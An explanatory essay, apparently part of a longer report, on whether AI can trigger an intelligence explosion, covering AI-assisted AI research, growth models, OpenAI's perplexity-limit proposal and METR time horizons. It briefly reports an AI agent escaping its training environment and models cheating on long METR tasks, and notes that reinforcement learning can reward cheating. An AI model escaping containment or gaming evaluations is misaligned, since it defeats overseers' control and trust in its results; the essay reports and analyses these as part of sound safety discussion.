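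The singularity argument depends partly on what people want from a proof. Someone who only needs to know that a statement is true can rely on a computer-checked proof without reading it, but using its ideas elsewhere requires understanding them. If only people can understand them, human attention becomes the next bottleneck, and a machine that proves theorems ten times faster mostly produces more unread proofs.

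But machines may be able to do some of the reading too. On the day Alpöge announced the proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of another proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had already spent months studying the draft. According to Torres, other readers told Vakil within about eight hours of problems that AI models had helped them find.

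Mathematicians have also begun to understand some of the AI results. One of OpenAI's October papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that such a result had seemed like "complete science fiction". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof, and that one of them called its implications "staggering". In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give more credit for explaining and simplifying proofs and less for being first to prove something.

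How far the ability extends beyond mathematics is harder to judge. Williams suggests that it may not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so the same models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. This limit would rule out Good's ultraintelligent machine for now, but it would be less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because mathematics and coding make up much of the work of improving AI.

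## AI systems that do AI research

The feedback test applies most directly to AI research because a better AI system, unlike a better pump, can help invent its successor. The systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 have many of the skills this research needs. But AI researchers also have to choose experiments, find or make training data, and share a limited supply of computers.

AI already does part of AI research, and AI developers publish figures on how much. These figures need careful reading because a company can write far more code without doing research much faster, and it can do research faster without its next system being a much better researcher.

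### Thresholds based on research ability

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop, defines its main thresholds by what a system can do in AI research. For each threshold, it estimates an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster AI methods would improve than if people worked without AI.

| Level | Meaning | Estimated multiplier |
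|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

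The definition of a superhuman coder is unusually exact about the human baseline and the computing required. With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. That is at least 900 times as much coding labour, but AI research is estimated to progress only 5 times as fast, because somebody still has to decide what to test and the tests still take computing time. A superhuman AI researcher would also decide what to test.

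A multiplier of 5 speeds up research by a fixed factor, and the rate rises further only as AI advances from one level to the next. A step that would take human researchers ten years takes two years at a multiplier of 5 and less than five months at 25, so progress between levels accelerates unless each step is much harder than the one before. The multipliers are the forecasters' own judgments, since there is not yet a superhuman AI researcher to measure.

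### AlphaEvolve and Google's own computers

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that improved on some known solutions in mathematics, was an early example of AI improving the computing behind AI. In a 2025 paper, Google DeepMind reported several results from the company's own systems:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.
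- Faster code for one of the calculations used to train Gemini, Google's main AI model, sped up that calculation by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- A simpler version of one circuit, which engineers checked, went into the design of a future AI chip.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write its programs, so in the second result Gemini helped to train its own successor. But the effect was small. Making a calculation 23% faster saves about 19% of its running time. If that cut the whole training run by 1%, the calculation took up only about 5% of the run, and by the bottleneck formula even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If every generation of Gemini cut the training time of the next by 1%, halving it would take 69 generations.

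Google measured these gains on working systems, so they are better evidence than people's impressions of how much AI helps. But the method only works on problems that a program can score automatically, such as making a piece of code run faster. A research idea that might take a year to show results is hard to score this way.

### Far more code, somewhat faster research

Infobae, citing Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times its 2024 level.

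Research sped up by far less than 45-fold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI assistance had made its AI research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

A 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted such a gap. Its guess was that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code. For example, an engineer might ask Claude for a thousand-line tool to draw one chart that they would otherwise have done without.

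The share of research that AI does is a more useful measure than the share of code it writes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the share led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it. If those models give AI agents too much credit, the 26% is too high, though such a bias would not easily explain the whole rise.

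If Claude did 26% of the researchers' old workload instantly and nothing else changed, the bottleneck formula implies that research would go 1.35 times as fast. This rough estimate could be too low because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or too high because some of the work Claude leads may be work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

Another experiment tested judgment, which is closer to the research taste that Iyer considers the scarce ability. Anthropic compared how Claude and human researchers chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. Choosing a good next step is an important part of research, but it is a smaller decision than choosing which project to spend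 a year on.

Even if researchers become much more productive, progress speeds up by less, because experiments still need computers. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model made staff roughly four times as productive, and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions both numbers. The table compares the estimates. Its last column assumes that progress rises as a fixed power of labour, so a power of 1 would mean that progress rises in proportion to labour.

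| Source of the estimate | Speed-up in labour needed to double progress | Implied power |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood's author | About 5 times | 0.43 |
| The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, as Redwood's author understands its model | About 8 times | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 0.19 |

If the fourfold gain were real, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast on the first estimate and 1.3 times as fast on the last. Both fit Anthropic's statement that research had not yet doubled in speed, so we can't use that statement to choose between them. The difference matters more for larger gains. With a 900-fold gain in labour, progress would be 19 times as fast on the first estimate and less than 4 times as fast on the last.

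### Whether the successors are improving faster

Faster research continues the feedback loop only if it produces better AI systems. The most striking evidence that this is happening comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of this measure on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

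*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) is an analysis of the 13 models in the record, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It fits two straight lines to the models' losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss would fall more in the nine months after the break (0.12) than it had from 2022 until the break (less than 0.09). Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

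Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits the data come from a small sample. The models also don't all split text into the same units, which can affect the scores. Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, though the post doubts this.

The sevenfold increase in how fast the loss is falling is also measured from an unusually low baseline, since the loss hardly fell in the earlier period. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. During that time OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training.

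This suggests an explanation that does not involve help from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power it had been unable to use before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not insist that this happened, but thinks that anyone who credits AI has to rule it out first.

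If the cause is a backlog of human research, the loss should soon return to falling slowly, because the backlog will run out. If the cause is AI research, the loss should keep falling fast, and perhaps faster, as the new models help develop their successors. Nine months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In late 2025, Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. Many people credit Claude's help with coding. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's models had a very similar doubling of pace in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to help much. If help from AI had sped up the field again in 2025, one might expect the fastest company to be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up about twofold,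 once. Anthropic may simply have benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good answers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also connects the earlier speed-up to such training. Three of its four measures accelerated around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not accelerate.

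Pretraining loss can also be a poor guide to ability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2026, loss seems to have changed without a matching change in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the sharp break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two indexes of capability. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

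AI is probably making AI research somewhat faster, and the newest models are improving quickly, but nobody has yet shown that the faster research explains much of that improvement.

### When better AI outruns harder problems

The idea production function, which relates the pace of new ideas to the number of researchers, shows what it would take for the loop to sustain itself. Ord adapts it to AI research by making two changes. A now stands for the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power provides. And machines do all the research, so the number of researchers, S, depends on A:

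S = C × A

Here C is the computing power available for research. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the function gives the growth rate of A:

g = α × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = α × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

The amount that A gains each year is its growth rate times its current level:

dA/dt = α × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

As before, λ describes how much extra researchers add to progress, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power stays fixed, the exponent 1 + λ − β determines how A grows. If the exponent is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and below 1 it keeps falling.

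Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so the exponent is 1.3. When efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers also doubles, and together they produce 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much. But ideas are 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as hard to find. Progress is therefore 1.74/1.41, or 1.23, times as fast, and each doubling takes 81% as long as the last.

If the values are swapped, so that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the exponent is 0.7. The extra researchers produce only 1.41 times as much while ideas become 1.74 times as hard to find, so each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Progress slows down even though AI is still doing all the research and improving itself.

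In the table, efficiency starts at 1, and all three versions begin at a pace that would double it in a year.

| Year | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 8 | 26 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 16 | 380 |

In the last column, efficiency would become infinite before the end of the fifth year. Yet after one year the three versions are so close that real measurements are too rough to tell them apart. Ord also warns that returns can change along the way, so even a precise measurement of today's exponent could not confirm or rule out an explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

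Estimates of β for AI have to come from the history of AI. The values used earlier for the whole economy, 2 and 2.4, would put the exponent well below 1, but they describe technology in general, where a 1% advance is much harder to achieve than a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI software.

That history may be misleading because some improvements in method help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run with 100,000 times the computing power 4 times as efficient. If a company's computing power had grown that much, it might credit the whole fourfold gain to research. With computing power fixed, as in Ord's equation, the same research would have achieved much less. Davidson thinks the error is probably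 small because companies likely measure their progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time.

The equation also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If Redwood's estimate is right and doubling progress takes five times the labour, λ is about 0.43, and the exponent exceeds 1 only if β is below 0.43. With Anthropic's estimate, β would have to be below 0.19. These limits may be too strict, because overall progress also includes gains from buying more computers, and faster researchers do little to speed up those gains.

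Even with a very high exponent, the model would describe an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence, because the number of AI researchers grows without any of them getting smarter. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### How long each round takes

The equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, a better training method helps with research only after somebody has trained a new model with it. Ord therefore also considers separate rounds of improvement, each with its own generation time.

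A simple case is the speed explosion, which Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described in 1985. Computer speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six more months and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The time per round must shrink towards zero, because otherwise only a finite number of rounds could happen before any given date, each adding a finite amount. Ord shows that growth without limit by a fixed date requires the total time for all the rounds to be finite and the total gain to be infinite.

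Large gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Suppose successive generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on. These times approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so ability stays finite at every date. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the times add up to about 100 years. Ability becomes infinite by then, even if the gains shrink to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

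The process that reaches infinity can be the less dramatic of the two. In Ord's example with slower-shrinking rounds, which never reaches infinity, each round multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability would be a 620-digit number after 25 months. In the example that does reach infinity, people would wait most of a century to see anything remarkable.

A real generation time probably has a minimum. The table shows Solomonoff's doublings with and without a shortest possible time of three months.

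| Years | Speed with no minimum | Speed if no round can take less than three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | No limit | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |

Once the rounds stop getting shorter, computers become 16 times as fast each year. This growth rate is much higher than at the start, when computers took two years to double in speed, but it no longer increases. If each round added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it, speed would rise by the same amount each year once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

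A minimum round length does not have to end the acceleration, because each round can bring a larger gain than the last. If AI became so good at research that one three-month round doubled its ability, the next quadrupled it and the next multiplied it by 16, growth would keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite. Ord thinks this intermediate kind of growth is much more likely than economists' equations suggest.

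The minimum length of a round depends on what the AI improves. In Ord's examples, redesigning the software around a model might take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The quickest loops would probably run out of gains soon, because they change little of the system. For pretraining, gw cites outside estimates that a company's largest training runs take three to four months. Faster chips or more efficient training could shorten these runs, but a company may prefer to use the gains to train a bigger model.

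Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. A sustained fall in these times would be more informative than a rising share of AI-written code, because it would show that the loop is getting faster.

### From AI research to other technologies

A machine that was good only at building AI systems that are better at AI research would be an example of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, in which a capacity keeps growing without bringing anything else people care about. Technology in general would accelerate only if skill at AI research carried over to developing things like medicines, batteries and engines.

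A model's measured ability may not carry over directly to its work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in many jobs. A new employee improves over several months by learning from mistakes, and models are bad at this. Ord lists learning on the job, learning from few examples and creativity among the skills that a model might still lack after a large rise in its measured ability.

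The more plausible route is indirect. An AI system that knows nothing about batteries might still build another system that understands them, much as Chalmers's programming machine could write a program that is good at chemistry. It could also work on the missing learning abilities, since developing them is itself a problem in AI research.

But the builder needs data to train the new system on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of the public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, so the ratio may differ for the most advanced models. If data matters this much, an AI researcher can't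 improve a battery-designing system just by thinking, because somebody has to make and test batteries to get the data. Gains in AI research are therefore likely to carry over first to software, where a computer can produce the data and check the results.

### Patel and Erdil

People who know this evidence well still disagree about what will happen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He expects it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

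Patel gives two main reasons for changing position. The first is that AI has made very rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, and much of AI research seems to be checkable in this way. The second is evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, including an assessment by METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. Patel then argues that automated research would produce so much progress in a single year that the remaining gaps in other fields would soon close.

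Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil, who co-wrote *Explosive growth from AI automation*, accepts that AI could transform the economy but doubts that AI research can advance much faster than everything else. In a 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil argued that research needs computing power and real-world data as well as labour, so multiplying the labour alone soon brings diminishing returns. Erdil also thought that AI still lacked many abilities that people take for granted, and that each might take much more computing power to acquire.

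Patel's comparison with mathematics is good evidence that AI will become excellent at parts of AI research, but checking a training method takes much more computing power than checking a proof. A computer can check a proof in hours, whereas a new method may need a large training run. Small runs can be misleading. In Davidson's example, a researcher who tested the new design only at small scale would see a 10% gain and might abandon an idea as useful as quadrupling the computing power. Human researchers have the same problem, and AI might get better at predicting which small results will hold up. Still, an avalanche in AI research would need computing power for experiments that the one in mathematics did not require.

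The weakest step in Patel's forecast is the one from automating AI research to automating every other field by 2030, for the same reasons that progress in batteries is slower than progress in software. Erdil's argument also has a weakness, because it treats computing power as a limit on AI research when much of that research aims to reduce the computing power needed.

Part of the gap between 2030 and 2040 may exist because Patel and Erdil are predicting different events. An AI could match every human expert while people still did much of the world's physical work, so Patel's event could happen years before Erdil's full automation. Shorter-term predictions will be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

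## The proposal to limit AI by how well it predicts text

Forecasters can argue about superintelligence without agreeing on how to measure it, but a company that promises to stop at some level of ability needs a numerical measure. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). They suggested measuring this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

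### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains the proposal, argues both for building smarter AI and for limiting how far it gets ahead of people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

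Altman and Brockman want the limits to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Constantin reports that in September an AI agent got out of the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. Altman and Brockman write that the company then paused work on its strongest models, and that this hurt it competitively. But their essay does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a moving limit can still slow companies down if somebody enforces it.

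The measure came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the company's own scores eight days earlier. Under his plan, companies would not cross the first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour to some agreed standard, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

### How to calculate perplexity

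A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25 at three successive positions. The losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 0.73, so the perplexity is about 2.07. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.07 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of 2.01, and a loss of 0.60 gives 1.82. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

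The table uses the losses listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third column, 1 divided by the perplexity, is the geometric mean (a kind of average) of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

| Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
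| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model that began to produce major results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", which OpenAI expects |

The average probability rose by only ten percentage points between a chatbot that often got school mathematics wrong and a model that solved open problems. Nobody could have predicted the second ability from the average probability alone. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point, saying that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A company that agreed to stop at an average probability of 0.70 would not know which abilities it was giving up.

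### Why prediction might track general ability

Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge amount of text.

The link between prediction and compression can be measured in bits. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that a token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so better predictions make smaller files. A million tokens of code would fit into about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99, and about 137 at a loss of 0.76. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proves a stricter version of the equivalence, in which next-token predictors correspond to compression methods that keep files in their original order.

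A good compressor should also be good at other things, the argument goes, because almost any ability can help to predict some piece of text. Someone who can multiply has a better chance of predicting what follows "347 × 86 =", and someone who understands a program can better predict the line that fixes its bug. A model that keeps improving at prediction will run out of easy patterns to learn, such as spelling and grammar, and will have to learn harder ones.

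Evidence also supports the link. Pass cites an experimental study in which language models' ability to compress text correlated highly with their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined 19 reasoning models with published weights. A formula using only each model's release date and its loss before later training accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

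Limiting loss also has practical advantages. A company can measure loss before a model has learned to do any particular job. A limit on loss would also still apply if gains in efficiency let a company train a better model without exceeding a limit on computing power.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

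The most serious is that loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives these figures, in which the last column is Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but comes third on the index. The two models above it, o1 and o3, are reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so perplexity does not measure what a model gains by reasoning before it answers. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

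Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure by changing how they train a model or format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model gives the letter Z no chance of ever appearing, so the first Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is otherwise. A subtler trick would be to make a model give half of its probability to a token that never occurs. This would add 0.69 to its loss, so a model with a loss of 0.60 would score 1.29 and look worse than GPT-3.5. Anyone could then recover the original model by setting the software to ignore that token. An inspector with access to the model would probably notice this, but OpenAI has not proposed an inspector.

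Even when companies are honest, their scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models compress a file equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first has an average loss of 0.70 per token, the second has 0.875, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. Ivanov corrected for this, but each company also tests its models on its own private code. Kaplan concludes that one can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling, but not the losses themselves.

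The third objection is that companies could still improve their models through reinforcement learning after reaching the limit. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan thinks this "may be a more dangerous path". One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can include cheating.

Ivanov's data suggest that if perplexity had stood still, progress would have continued at about 52% of its pace, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Among models with the same perplexity, the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. Halving the pace would be a large effect for one rule, but a real limit would probably slow progress by less, because companies would move money and researchers from pretraining to the stages the limit didn't cover. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading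 companies' closed models.

Ivanov also found that it made little difference whether the test text was code or ordinary web pages. This partly answers a criticism from Ord, who suspected that OpenAI's scores had improved because newer models trained on more code.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

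### People predict text worse than small models do

OpenAI wants limits set relative to human performance, which requires knowing how well people predict text. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research ran two experiments to measure this.

In one experiment, about 60 people read passages from the web and guessed each next token. They were correct about 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was correct nearly half the time, and even a model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters did slightly better than the people.

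A guess at the next token isn't enough to calculate perplexity, which requires a probability for every possible token. No person can give 50,000 probabilities for each word, so in the other experiment people saw two tokens, one of which really came next, and said how likely each was to be the right one. The researchers estimated human perplexity from these answers, and it was again worse than that of small language models.

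The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who had little practice at an odd task. Tokens often break words in unnatural places, and web pages are full of formatting that a model has seen millions of times. But people would have to improve enormously with training to catch up with GPT-3.

If "smarter than human" meant having a lower perplexity than a person, small models that had invented nothing were smarter than human by 2022 at the latest. People can invent things without being good at predicting the next word of a web page. The human level of perplexity is therefore about as informative as the human level at arithmetic. It would also be useless as a limit, since it would forbid models that could barely write a coherent essay.

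The stated aim of OpenAI's proposal is to control how far AI exceeds people, but it measures AI by text prediction, which offers no human benchmark that anyone would want to use. In practice, the limits would depend on how well people can monitor the models rather than on any comparison with human intelligence.

Perplexity passes the comparison test for models from one company and, with some effort, for models and people. It easily passes the reach test. It fails the consequence test at the human level, though a much lower loss may still matter. The models that solved famous problems had low losses, but they had also undergone a great deal of reinforcement learning, so a low loss may be necessary for such work without being enough.

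The feedback test is harder to apply. AI systems doing AI research could have caused part of the recent sharp fall in OpenAI's loss, but a backlog of human research might also explain it. Loss would also be a poor measure of an intelligence explosion, because it has a floor. Some of what people write is arbitrary, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable, and no model, however intelligent, could fully predict it. If the floor were 0.50, a model with a loss of 0.55 could improve by only 0.05, even if its ability to invent kept doubling.

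A safety limit needs a number that rises or falls with the danger, whether or not intelligence is a quantity. Whether perplexity is such a number is a question of evidence. The writer Mike Brock would reject the whole exercise, because he thinks nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) recalls that the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in 1923 as whatever intelligence tests test. OpenAI invites Brock's criticism by calling perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

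### METR's time horizon

METR, the evaluator that analysed OpenAI's losses, measures models in units of human working time. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is how long the experts take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

If a model has a time horizon of 12 hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, it will complete 80% of tasks that take an expert three hours and 20% of those that take 48 hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which may be minutes.

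METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3 times as long each year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a more recent estimate of one doubling every 129 days since 2023, or about 7 times as long each year.

Individual figures are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 tasks would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of them and estimated the rest. Cheating adds to the uncertainty, since according to Metavert, reviewers decided that at least 16% of the apparent successes on these long tasks were not legitimate.

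The time horizon seems closer to invention than perplexity is, because invention usually takes a long time. The time horizon also includes what a model learns through reinforcement learning, and a company can't improve its score by making the model predict text better or worse. But Ord's warning about narrow measures still applies, since the time horizon could become infinite while other abilities lag behind.

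To see why, suppose a machine has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each stretch of work that would take an expert an hour. It is then more likely to fail at longer tasks. The table shows how its time horizon depends on how often it succeeds at one-hour tasks.

| Success at one-hour tasks | Mean time between failures | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 99% | 99.5 hours | 69 hours |
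| 99.9% | 1,000 hours | 693 hours |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

Each row after the first shows a small improvement in the left-hand column and a tenfold or infinite one in the right-hand column. Steady progress is enough to reach the bottom row. If the failure rate on one-hour tasks started at 4% and fell by one percentage point a year, the horizon would go from 17 hours to 23, 34 and 69, and would become infinite in the fourth year. A plot of the horizon alone would curve sharply upwards, even though the failure rate had fallen by the same amount each year.

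Real machines will not reach exactly 100%. Changing the scale of a measure can also make a curve look steeper or flatter without changing what happened, as with chess ratings. But Ord's point is about more than scale, because reliability at one kind of work is different from ability at others. For example, a calculator has a practically unlimited time horizon for sums but can't invent anything.

METR's newest results show which abilities might lag. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends the measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found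 none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing a useful test takes some invention, and the model has no answer key to check its work against. A model could therefore have a very long time horizon on software tasks with clear goals and still contribute little to deciding what is worth building. But the experiment covers only one kind of design task, and models may soon succeed at it.

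### What a measure of inventive ability would record

A better measure for the singularity argument would count inventions that work and that others go on to use, rather than ideas. It would also have to compare the machine with people who had the same equipment and budget but only the tools that existed before the machine.

Experimenters could give matched teams the same unsolved engineering problems and let half the teams use the machine. If the teams with the machine took three months to solve problems that took the others twelve, the machine would make that kind of invention four times as fast. The experimenters would have to report cost separately, since a team that finished four times as fast by spending a hundred times as much would not change an industry.

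They would also need to record how much people helped and who chose the problems. Giving teams a list of problems leaves out the choice of what to invent, so some teams would have to start with only a budget. The results would need to be reported separately for fields such as software, chemistry and machinery, since an average could hide the fact that a machine did well in only one field.

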